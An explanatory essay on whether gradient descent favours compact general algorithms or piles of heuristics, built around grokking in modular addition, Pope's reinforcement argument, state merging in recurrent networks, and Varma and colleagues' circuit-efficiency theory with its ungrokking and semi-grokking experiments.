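# Whether gradient descent favours compact general algorithms or accumulations of shallow heuristics

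## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets them by running the network on examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs match the known answers. Many settings of the weights match the same examples, and the resulting networks can work quite differently. One may have stored the answers, another may apply a collection of rules of thumb, and a third may run a single procedure that also works on inputs outside its training data. The question is which kind of network gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to produce, and under what conditions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues ask whether a chess network searches ahead or relies purely on collections of simple heuristics.

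### How training works

The terms are easier to understand with a task small enough to write out in full, such as addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around after 112, as hours on a clock wrap after 12, so 80 + 50 = 130 becomes 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and 113 possible answers.

For each pair the network produces 113 raw scores, called logits, one per candidate answer. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities: exponentiate each one and divide by the total. The loss is a single number for how badly the network is doing. The usual choice here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the D training examples:

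loss = −(1/D) Σ log [ exp(logit of the right answer) / Σ exp(logit of each answer) ]

A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of log 113, about 4.73. One that puts 99% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.01. The loss never reaches zero, so even after a network gets every training answer right, training can lower the loss further by widening the gap between the right answer's logit and the others.

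Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight a little at each step. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used settings for this same task that shrink each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that does nothing to lower the loss halves in about 700 steps. The parameter norm is the overall size of the weights, usually measured as the square root of the sum of their squares.

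A circuit is a part of a network's internal mechanism that turns inputs into an output or an intermediate result. A network can run several circuits in parallel, each contributing to the same logits, and training can strengthen one circuit while another weakens.

### Memorised answers, heuristics and a compact algorithm

Phillip Isola, lecturing at MIT, compares memorisation to a filing cabinet that stores each training input with its answer, so that the answer can be looked up if the same input appears again. Nanda and colleagues trained on roughly 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs, or 30%. A model that only memorised those pairs would get all of them right but have no stored answer for the other 8,900 or so.

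A heuristic is a rule that helps on some inputs and fails or doesn't apply on the rest. "If one of the numbers is 0, answer with the other" gives the answer for 225 pairs. "If both numbers are below 57, the answer is at least as large as either of them" applies to about a quarter of the pairs, and only narrows down the answer. Unlike a memorised answer, both rules work on pairs outside the training data.

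A compact algorithm is a single procedure that has a short description and gives correct outputs over the whole domain. Modular addition, for example, takes less than a line of code in most programming languages.

Heuristics fall between memorising and generalising, but people often use only those two categories and count heuristics under whichever suits their argument. The middle category became hard to ignore when *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the language models it studied did arithmetic by neither memorising nor generalising. One of its examples is a neuron that raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range.

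A single network can also combine these categories. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a small network on three quarters of the pairs for a smaller modulus. After the memorising phase, it was right on every training pair and its mirror image (b + a where it had seen a + b), but wrong on all other unseen pairs. The network had memorised the training pairs, and it got their mirror images right because its design sums the representations of the two numbers before doing anything else, so their order cannot matter.

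One kind of solution can also replace another during a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to fill in the blanks of operation tables. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the table. On division modulo 97, with half the table used for training, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there became near perfect only at around a million. The team named this delayed generalisation grokking.

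That run used no weight decay. In a comparison on another table, though, weight decay more than halved the data needed relative to most other changes the team tried. Grokking also did not always appear. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table. An explainer from Google PAIR likewise reports that grokking disappears when model size, weight decay or data size is not right. Researchers dispute why it happens, but the training data alone could not have forced the change, since the network already fitted them almost perfectly before it generalised.

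### The trigonometric procedure for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 and worked out what it was computing. It goes like this:

1. Place each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. The network stores the position as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The main network used five circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
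2. Add the angles. The middle layers multiply coordinates together and combine them by the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and its partner for the sine. The wrapping takes care of itself, because 130/113 of a turn ends at the same point as 17/113 of a turn.
3. Compare the result with every candidate answer c, by computing cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer.
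4. Sum over the circles. The total is the logit for c.

The last step needs more than one circle. Take 80 + 50 again, and compare the right answer, 17, with the wrong answer 25. On the circle with k = 14, 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. On the circle with k = 35, it scores −0.99. Over all five circles, weighted equally, 25 gets about 1.4 and the right answer gets 5, because the cosines all equal 1 at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

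The evidence that the network does this is unusually good. A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose significantly, and when they deleted everything except the five, it fell by 70%. Removing from the last hidden layer the ten directions that carry the five circles raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability. But this is one tiny network on one tidy task, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric scheme outside transformers that read symbols, in an image-generating model that does the sums on pictures.

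### What "compact" can mean

The trigonometric procedure is clearly more compact than a table, but compactness can be measured in at least three ways, which do not always agree.

The oldest measure of compactness is description length, the number of bits needed to state something. The answers in the full table take about 87,000 bits. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses this measure to define memorisation as the limit of zero compression, where the description grows with the dataset and not with the complexity of the underlying regularity. A general procedure stays the same length however many examples arrive, but not every table has one. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) states a theorem to the effect that most programs have no succinct algorithm behind them. Something like this must hold because there are far fewer short descriptions than long tables, so fewer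 than one table in a million can be shortened by even 20 bits.

The transformer above has over 200,000 weights, which at 32 bits each take more than seventy times as many bits as the table they replace. The short description is of the procedure that someone extracts from the weights, and its length depends on the language used to state it.

A second meaning of "compact" is small parameter norm. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Weight decay acts directly on parameter norm, but not on description length. However, networks that compute the same function can have different norms. In a common type of network, multiplying the weights entering a neuron by ten and dividing those leaving it by ten changes the norm but leaves every output the same.

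Finally, a solution's volume is the size of the surrounding region of parameter space in which nearly every setting of the weights works about as well. Some solutions have a wide region, while others work only with precisely set weights. A forum discussion, *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, mentions a theory that grokking is a competition between generalising solutions with large basins and memorising ones with small basins. A random search would tend to land in the larger region, whatever its norm.

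These measures may well coincide in modular addition with plenty of data, but they can easily differ elsewhere. They can also differ from the number of working parts, which is what "compact" casually suggests. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and changed only how the training signal spread across neurons. Ordinary training put the trigonometric computation into about 154 effective neurons out of 256, while the altered training spread it over 254. Parameter norm and training loss stayed within a few percent, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The two networks therefore ran the same algorithm at nearly the same norm, but one used about 65% more effective neurons. The claim that training favours compact solutions can be tested only once the measure of compactness is specified.

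### The same function by different mechanisms

A function is the complete table of inputs and outputs, and a mechanism is the way a network computes the outputs from the inputs. Addition modulo 113 is a simple function, but a network could compute it by storing all 12,769 answers. Showing that training favours simple functions therefore does not establish which mechanisms it favours.

Even among networks that generalise, the mechanism varies. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the procedure above the Clock, and shows that similar networks often learn a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. If the points are nearly opposite, their average lies close to the centre and gives almost no information about the answer, so a single circle is unreliable for such pairs. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza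 in parallel.

Whether these count as different algorithms depends on how closely one compares them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one scheme, in which each neuron fires on a set of candidates that includes the right answer and the network picks the candidate that the sets share. Arithmetic modulo 91 gives an exact version: if the answer leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their bound gives six random frequencies at modulus 113 for the right answer to lead by a tenth of the maximum score with 90% probability.

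An algorithm can be hard to distinguish from a pile of heuristics, because a neuron that fires on a set of candidates looks a lot like a heuristic. A clearer example comes from He and colleagues, who describe a fully trained network of 512 neurons in which each neuron handles one frequency and gives a noisy, biased vote. The votes add up to a score that peaks at the right answer, with false peaks about half as high at twice the first number and twice the second. The network adds every pair correctly, although no single neuron can add.

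This is a compact algorithm by the definition used here, because one short rule generates all the neurons: each neuron has a frequency and a phase (a starting angle), the phases are evenly spaced, and each output phase is double the input phase. Adding neurons does not lengthen the rule. A collection of range detectors with unrelated boundaries is not compact, because a description of it would have to list every boundary.

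The same test applies to a small set of heuristics that together cover every input. "If the sum is below 113, give the sum" and "otherwise subtract 113" each cover only part of the domain, but together they are short and complete, so they form a compact algorithm with a branch. Power and colleagues' networks learned something similar, generalising on an operation that divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even.

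A list of 113 rules for addition modulo 113, each of the form "if the first number is 5, move the second on by 5", is harder to classify. The list grows with the modulus, but the single rule "move the second number on by the first" gives the same results. A network could hold either, and its outputs would be the same. Some cases will fall in between, and their classification will be a matter of degree.

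### The two positions

The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues for compact algorithms. It hypothesises that deep learning works because training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a composition of small pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. Real data have structure, and a procedure that captures the structure is simpler than thousands of stored associations. Modular addition is a clear example of this. On this view, larger networks look messy mostly because of the tools researchers use to study them. Someone probing the transistors of a games console would also see a mess, even though the console is running a program.

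*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, argues instead that networks consist of heuristics, meaning simple, local functions learned from the training data. Each layer contains many of them, and later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. On this view, networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training, and larger models are more powerful mostly because they have learned more heuristics and more ways to combine them. Any search or planning would also be made of heuristics. The post concedes that almost anything can be decomposed into heuristics if their number is unlimited, and its testable claim depends on people being able to understand the pieces. It also grants that training would probably reach a general algorithm in the limit, but holds that models can become transformative long before then.

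## Whether general circuits win because more examples reinforce them

In the grokking runs above, the networks had already fitted their training data and still went on to find a general solution. One explanation comes down to counting: a general circuit helps on more examples, so more examples strengthen it. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes this argument. Its premises are:

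1. Each training example pushes the weights towards circuits that lower the loss on that example.
2. A general circuit lowers the loss on more examples than a narrow one, so it gets more pushes.
3. Training on other examples wears a narrow circuit away, and only its own examples repair it. Noise and weight decay add to the wear.
4. Narrow circuits are easier to form, so they come first.

If all four hold, general circuits arrive late but last longer, and eventually take over the work of the narrow ones.

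Pope illustrates this with attention heads, the components of a transformer that detect particular symbols in the input and write something to the output in response. Suppose a network can store two facts either in separate heads or in one shared head. Training strengthens each separate head only when its own fact comes up, but strengthens the shared head when either does. Both arrangements are memorisation and would fail on unseen inputs, so the shared head is more "general" only in the sense that it is right on more training examples. Pope expects real generalisation later, when a circuit can cover more examples only by computing the underlying rule.

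The toy case depends on the two facts sharing weights. If one head stored them in separate weights, neither fact would get more reinforcement than before.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, had already made a similar argument in terms of gradients. Take two examples, a and b, and suppose the network can improve on each in two equally good ways, one of which is common to both. The total gradient is then

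g = g_a1 + 2g_ab + g_b1

so the weights move twice as far in the shared direction. With m examples, the loss falls roughly m times faster if their gradients all agree than if they are unrelated.

Chatterjee tested this on 60,000 handwritten digits, with some of the labels shuffled. The network eventually fitted every label, but it learned the correct ones faster. Chatterjee then limited the most extreme gradients for each weight in each batch of 100 examples. When the limit applied to at least the two highest and two lowest values, training accuracy no longer rose above the share of correct labels. No run used weight decay or any other explicit penalty. This is decent evidence that memorisation depends on gradients that few examples support, at least on an easy image task.

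If shared directions were always stronger, the network should learn general patterns first, but in grokking it memorises answers first. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that the intuition holds only at the beginning of training, while the network still gets most examples wrong. After that, a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient. Pope's fourth premise allows for the order seen in grokking but doesn't explain it.

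### Shah's replies and the learning-rate experiments

Rohin Shah explained grokking differently. A function that memorises is complicated, so training gets it only to, say, 95% confidence. The network then drifts more or less at random until it finds the general function, which is simpler, so training can easily push it to 99%.

Pope objected that the change was too slow for that. Accuracy on unseen data rose from about step 30,000 to step 800,000, or roughly three quarters of training, and it seems to jump in the published plot only because the axis is logarithmic. Such a gradual rise looks more like many rounds of merging. In a replication, the loss on unseen data began to fall at around step 13,000, about 10,000 steps before the training loss did.

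Shah conceded that his account didn't predict the early fall. But on the point about speed, he replied that the gradients are tiny once a network has fitted its data, so even a direct switch to one general circuit would take a long time.

He also thought Pope was probably right about most networks. Shallow circuits that combine gradually would explain why language models have smooth loss curves. He suggested that grokking happens when no such gradual path exists and the network has to go straight from memorised answers to the true rule. He therefore largely accepted Pope's general claim, but not grokking as evidence for it.

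As a test, Shah proposed raising the learning rate (the size of each step) once grokking has started. If tiny gradients are the only obstacle, this should speed up the rest of grokking by about the same factor. A sequence of mergers need not speed up in this way. Tom Lieberum, who later co-authored the modular-addition analysis with Nanda and colleagues, tried the test, and so did Pope.

| Experiment | Change in learning rate | Result |
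|---|---|---|
| Lieberum, modular addition | 10 times, once grokking began | Remaining stage took about 150 steps instead of 1,700 |
| Lieberum, modular addition | 100 times, once grokking began | Accuracy collapsed |
| Pope | 10 times, after step 1,000 | Never converged on unseen data |
| Pope | 50 times, after step 1,000 | Converged sooner, after a sharp drop in training accuracy |
| Lieberum, permutations of five objects | Increases during training | Never helped |
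| Lieberum, modular division | 5 times, from the start | Worked very well |
| Lieberum, modular division | 5 times, once grokking began | Destroyed the progress made |

Shah first took the addition result as fairly strong support, then concluded from the other results that "you can't just 10x the learning rate once grokking starts". Pope had argued that a speed-up wouldn't favour either account. These quick, informal runs don't settle the question.

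Later work suggests that raising the learning rate was a crude test because it enlarges every part of the update, including parts that are already moving fast and may overshoot. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) amplified only the part of the gradient that changes slowly over training, and grokking came more than 50 times sooner. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) made learning equally fast along all the main directions of the gradient, which in some cases removed the plateau.

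These results are mixed evidence for Pope's argument. Many examples plausibly support a component that stays the same from batch to batch, as the second premise requires. But that component must have been weak, or amplifying it would not have helped so much.

### Why a general circuit starts slowly

Slightly strengthening one part of a half-built circuit may barely lower the loss, so the gradient gives that part only a weak push. A circuit whose strength is the product of two weights, u and v, shows this. Say the right strength is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − uv)². Gradient descent then pushes

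- u upwards in proportion to v(1 − uv)
- v upwards in proportion to u(1 − uv)

The push on each weight, u or v, depends on the size of the other. If both start at 0.01, each gets a push of about 0.01. A one-weight circuit starting at the same value, with loss ½(1 − w)², gets a push of 0.99. As u and v grow, they strengthen the push on each other, so the circuit's strength follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau, a rapid rise and then a levelling off.

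With time measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, the one-weight circuit reaches half strength at about 0.7, the two-weight circuit at 4.6, and the three-weight circuit at about 99. If k times as many examples reinforce a circuit, its time is divided by k. The two-weight circuit therefore needs nearly seven times as many supporting examples as the one-weight circuit to reach half strength at the same time, and the three-weight circuit needs about 145 times as many.

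The trigonometric procedure for modular addition has several parts that are of little use alone: the positions on the circles, the multiplication and the comparison with each answer. A stored fact also needs one part to recognise the input and another to produce the answer. But if memorisation needs fewer parts to work together, it can come first even though only one example reinforces each memory. This supplies the missing reason for Pope's fourth premise, and it means that the number of examples behind a circuit doesn't by itself determine how fast the circuit grows.

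### Frequency against a heuristic that usually works

Pope's argument is strongest when a general rule competes with a memorized answer to a single example. In the modular-addition run with 3,830 training pairs, every pair reinforces the general rule, but only one reinforces each memorized answer. The advantage is much smaller over a heuristic that is right on 90% of examples, since nine examples reinforce the heuristic for every ten that reinforce the rule.

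In practice it can be worse than that, because a heuristic that forms first also reduces the error left for the general rule to correct. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out by how much. Their data had two features, a general one that always gives the label and a heuristic that agrees with it on a share λ of examples. The best the heuristic can do alone is to put probability λ on its answer. It is right on a share λ of examples, where the remaining error is 1 − λ, and wrong on a share 1 − λ, where the error is λ. The average error driving the general feature is thus 2λ(1 − λ). Without the heuristic it would be ½, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of

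4λ(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.6 the general feature keeps 96% of its gradient. At 0.9 it keeps 36%, and at 0.99 only 4%.

The heuristic does tend to form first if it is simpler. In one of their experiments, the general feature was the parity of ten bits (whether the number of −1s among them is even or odd) and the heuristic was the parity of four others. At λ = 0.9, the general feature's better coverage increases its initial gradient by a factor of only 1.25, while the heuristic's simplicity increases its own by a factor that grows roughly as the cube of the number of input bits.

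With unlimited fresh data, the networks still learned the general feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99, although far more slowly. But it did not take over the narrow circuit's work, contrary to the prediction. Qiu and colleagues found the two features in largely separate groups of neurons, and at high λ the heuristic's neurons kept their weights long after the general feature had formed, even with regularisation. The heuristic faded only when λ was low, around 0.6. Pope's own argument can explain this, because a rule that is right on 90% of examples gets repaired on all of those examples. Keeping the heuristic also lowers the loss a little as long as the general feature's predictions are less than fully confident.

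*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) tested a harder case, in which heuristics covered all the training data. Some of each example's coordinates placed it on one of two intertwined spirals, which gave the right label in every environment (a batch of data from one source). Other coordinates formed simple clusters that also gave the label, but in a different way in each environment. A straight boundary through the pooled clusters classified every training example correctly, so the spiral rule had no advantage in coverage.

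Networks trained with dropout, weight penalties and other standard regularisers failed on test data where the clusters were random. Only one method reached perfect test accuracy, and it updated a weight only when the gradients from different environments mostly agreed in sign. The ordinary averaged gradient also contained the signal from the spirals, but the signal from the clusters was much stronger.

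A change that helps every example a little can have the same average effect as one that helps a few examples a lot. Parascandolo and colleagues, like Chatterjee, had to modify gradient descent to make it reject narrow solutions. Ordinary training favours directions that many examples share, but it doesn't require them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* argues that once a collection of heuristics reaches a low enough loss, there may be little pressure to replace it.

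### Merging states that call for the same outputs

In Pope's account, narrow circuits combine into broader ones, but Pope doesn't say exactly what makes them combine. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) identifies a mechanism that combines them in one setting, without weight decay or any other penalty.

They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an internal state, a list of activations, from each step to the next. In the task, called streaming parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. The compact algorithm has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches state at every 1. The network had 100 hidden units and trained on every string of up to ten symbols. After training, it gave correct outputs on strings as long as 10,000 symbols.

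Van Rossem and Saxe treated nearly identical activations as one state, which let them draw the network's procedure as it developed. At first the procedure grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string, which is memorisation. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. When enough had merged that every transition led to an existing state, the network generalised to strings of all lengths at once.

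States merge because the network's outputs vary smoothly with its internal state. Suppose two strings have left the network in nearby states that call for the same outputs from then on, and one state already gives the right output. Moving the other state towards it then lowers the loss. Under a simplified model of two nearby states, their final distance d satisfies

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B is zero if the two states require the same output after every continuation in the training data, and positive otherwise. A is the square of the starting distance between the states minus a term that grows with N, the number of those continuations. The states merge if B is zero and A is negative, and otherwise stay apart.

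For a network with small initial weights, the condition is roughly that the required outputs agree and

C < N · G^(n − m)

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G, which is below 1, is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between states. The shorter of the two strings has length m, and the shortest continuation has length n. With m = 8 and n = 0, the multiplier on N is 256 if G is 0.5, but only 2.3 if G is 0.9. Smaller initial weights and more data both make merging easier.

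The experiments matched this well. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weights and the amount of data, every run fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect across a boundary. Where accuracy stayed at chance, the network kept its tree. They saw similar behaviour on randomly generated tasks with up to seven states.

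Frequency also matters here, through N, because more shared continuations make a merger more likely. But this mechanism is much stricter than Pope's. Two states that agree on 90% of continuations still have a positive B, so they don't merge. A heuristic that is usually right would therefore not merge into the general rule this way.

Merging also does not produce the smallest solution. States reached after short strings often fail the condition, and some matching pairs probably never come close enough to interact. The trained network therefore had many more than two states. A standard reduction procedure showed that the extra states were duplicates and that the network was equivalent to the two-state algorithm. The duplicates remained because training does not reward removing them once the outputs are correct.

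It is unclear how far this extends to transformers, which don't carry a single state from step to step. Van Rossem and Saxe saw states merge in the attention pattern of a transformer learning modular subtraction, but not in its hidden layer. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports that transformers fitted their training lengths on six of fifteen sequence tasks but extrapolated to longer sequences on none of them. It also proves that a network that reads positions, or one whose recurrent state drifts as the sequence grows, can fit the same training inputs and fail on longer ones.

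## How weight decay can replace memorisation with a general algorithm

The recurrent states merged without any penalty on the weights, but duplicates remained because removing them would not have lowered the loss. Weight decay penalises every weight, including those that maintain such leftovers. Varma and colleagues use this penalty to explain how a network that already fits its training data can still move from memorised answers to a general algorithm.

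They write the quantity that training lowers as

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · P²

where P is the parameter norm and α is the strength of weight decay. This is an approximation for their experiments, which used an optimiser that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

Larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy even after the model gets every training answer right. If the right answer's logit is 10 higher than each of the 112 others, the cross-entropy is about 0.005, and if it is 20 higher, about 0.0000002. But larger logits usually need larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where increasing the logits further would raise the penalty as much as it lowers the cross-entropy.

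An efficient circuit, which gets the same logits from smaller weights, can therefore reach a lower total loss. To compare two circuits, Varma and colleagues scale both to the same average logit and see which has the smaller norm. Grokking should then occur under three conditions:

1. A general circuit and a memorising circuit both fit the training data, but only the general one works on unseen inputs.
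2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

The network memorises first. As the general circuit grows, shifting norm to it lowers the total loss, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

A small simulation confirmed that these conditions are enough. It replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, one right everywhere and the other right on training inputs but confidently wrong elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the logits. The memorising table had twice the norm, and the general table started with a much weaker gradient. The general table began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising table, while the total norm fell. When the general table had the larger norm, the loss on unseen inputs stayed high. When both tables could grow equally fast,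 that loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

### The critical dataset size

The simulation assumes that the general circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues expect this in real networks because of the amount of data.

If a network trained with weight decay on D examples is retrained with one more, it should not, on average, become more efficient, because a more efficient network would also have been a better solution for the original D examples. If the old network already gets the new example right, the same weights still work and their norm need not change. Fitting an example it gets wrong takes extra norm.

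A general circuit is right on every new example, so its cost stays flat as D grows. A memorising circuit is wrong on nearly every new example, so its cost keeps rising. With only a handful of examples, memorising is presumably cheaper, since storing five answers takes less than building the whole trigonometric procedure. Call the norm that the general circuit needs for a given logit P_G, and the norm that the memorising circuit needs P_M(D). The critical dataset size, D_crit, is where they are equal:

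P_M(D_crit) = P_G

Weight decay favours memorisation when the training set is smaller than D_crit, and the general circuit when it is larger. Nanda and colleagues sketched an earlier version of this argument. A task with few possible inputs may have no D_crit, because storing every answer may still take a smaller weight norm than the general circuit.

The theory gives no formula for P_M(D). Suppose, for illustration, that each stored answer uses its own weights and adds the same amount, c, to the squared norm. Then P_M² = cD, and the two circuits have equal norms at D_crit = P_G²/c. At four times this dataset size, the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the general one.

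### How the circuits share the logits

A more efficient circuit does not always take over completely. In Varma and colleagues' model, a circuit contributing with weight w has norm w^(1/κ) · P, where P is its norm at w = 1 and κ describes how fast logits grow as the parameters grow. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the logits by c^κ, so doubling the parameters of a two-layer network quadruples its logits.

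Suppose both circuits give the same logits on the training data. The cross-entropy then depends only on the total weight, w_G + w_M, and the best split is the one with the lowest penalty:

(α/2) · [ w_G^(2/κ) · P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) · P_M² ]

If κ = 1, P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and the total weight is 10, the sum in brackets is 100 when the general circuit has all the weight. The sum reaches its minimum, 64 + 16 = 80, when the general circuit has 8 and the memorising circuit has 2. The memorising circuit therefore keeps a quarter as much weight as the general circuit, even though P_M is twice P_G. This happens because each circuit's penalty grows with the square of its weight, so moving a little weight from the general circuit to the memorising one reduces the first penalty by more than it increases the second.

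For any κ below 2, the best split is

w_M / w_G = (P_G / P_M)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

If the memorising circuit again needs twice the parameter norm for the same output, it keeps an eighth of the general circuit's weight at κ = 1.2, the value in the simulation, and a sixty-fourth at κ = 1.5. From κ = 2 upwards, the more efficient circuit gets all the weight. At exactly 2, the penalty is proportional to the weight, so every unit of weight adds a smaller penalty in the efficient circuit. Above 2, each further unit in a circuit adds less penalty than the one before, which favours concentrating all the weight in one circuit.

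The formula for the split between the two circuits does not include the decay strength α. Because α scales both circuits' penalties equally, it should affect how fast a network changes but not which circuit dominates, and D_crit should be the same at every strength.

The model also treats the circuits as separate sets of parameters whose outputs are added together only at the logits. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Varma called this "completely unrealistic" because networks that memorise and later generalise use many of the same weights for both. The case for the model therefore depends on its predictions.

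### Measuring the cost of each circuit

Varma and colleagues tested whether memorising requires larger weights as the dataset grows. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, varying the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random starting weights. To isolate memorisation, they gave the training pairs random answers, so there was no rule to learn. To isolate the general circuit, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric procedure accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits.

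As the dataset grew, networks trained on random answers needed a larger weight norm to produce a given logit, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed flat. This directly supports the central premise, although memorising random answers may not require exactly the same norm as memorising real sums. The norm required also varied widely between runs that differed only in their starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the generalising ones. The critical dataset size may therefore differ between runs.

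### Ungrokking

If efficiency decides the outcome, removing training data should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset of those pairs. They did ten runs at each of seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they named ungrokking.

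Accuracy after retraining changed sharply at a particular subset size, which was almost the same for every decay strength tested. On nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and permutations, accuracy often fell to nearly zero, and for most of these tasks the transition point again did not depend on decay strength.

This is the best evidence for the theory, because several other explanations of grokking predict something different. If generalising only required finding the right circuit, a network that already has the circuit should keep it. Pope's argument from reinforcement also predicts that the network will keep the general circuit, because more examples still reinforce it than any memorised answer, yet memorised answers replace it. Ordinary forgetting after training on new material doesn't explain the result either, since the subset contained nothing new.

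The theory predicts a threshold but not its location. Decay strength can still matter in practice because real training runs are finite. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained very small transformers on addition modulo 10 and found that 20% of runs grokked with no weight decay, 27% at strength 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. At the highest strength the networks learned almost nothing, presumably because the penalty outweighed the benefit of fitting the data.

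One of Nanda and colleagues' results is harder to explain with Varma and colleagues' model. With modulus 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised at decay strength 1 but did at strength 5. They suggested that so few pairs are easy to memorise, which is why it takes stronger decay to favour the general circuit. In Varma and colleagues' model, stronger decay can't change which circuit is favoured, so the difference would have to come from how quickly the networks generalise. The model could also be wrong here, because decay strength no longer cancels out if the ratio between the two circuits' weight norms changes as their logits grow.

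### Semi-grokking and the location of the threshold

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. If κ is below 2, the network should end up with a mixture of both and generalise only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. If κ is 2 or more, it should end up with only one. The theory allows either result, so it does not strictly predict semi-grokking.

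They trained ten networks from random weights at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, and one example they show reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. It then reached 100% as the parameter norm suddenly dropped, which would fit the network switching to a more efficient general circuit.

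Six runs in 200 are weak evidence for a stable mixture, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports middling accuracy across a range of about 1,000 training examples. Its accuracy figures average 11 runs, so some middling values could combine runs that generalised with runs that didn't, but it also shows a single run with partial generalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, credits the theory with predicting both semi-grokking and ungrokking, but the evidence for ungrokking is much stronger.

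Estimates of the threshold also differ, partly because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues varied the transformer's width (the number of values it keeps for each symbol) and found that wider models needed less data. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the threshold at about 25% of all pairs and considered generalisation below it impossible with ordinary training.

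| Experiment | Starting point | Result on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, width 128 | Networks that had generalised | About 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 examples |
| Varma and colleagues, width 128 | Random weights | About 70% accuracy in one run with around 2,000 examples |
| Huang and colleagues, width 64 | Random weights | Nearly perfect with 3,000 examples |
| Huang and colleagues, width 32 | Random weights | Nearly perfect with 4,000 examples |
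| Singh and colleagues, modulus 107 | Random weights | No generalisation with about 2,300 examples in 30,000 epochs |

The run trained on 1,532 examples, only 12% of the pairs, still generalised after about 18 million epochs. A limit of 25% therefore reflects how long researchers are willing to train more than which circuit is more efficient. Singh and colleagues also got networks to generalise with 20% of the pairs by training them to match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked.

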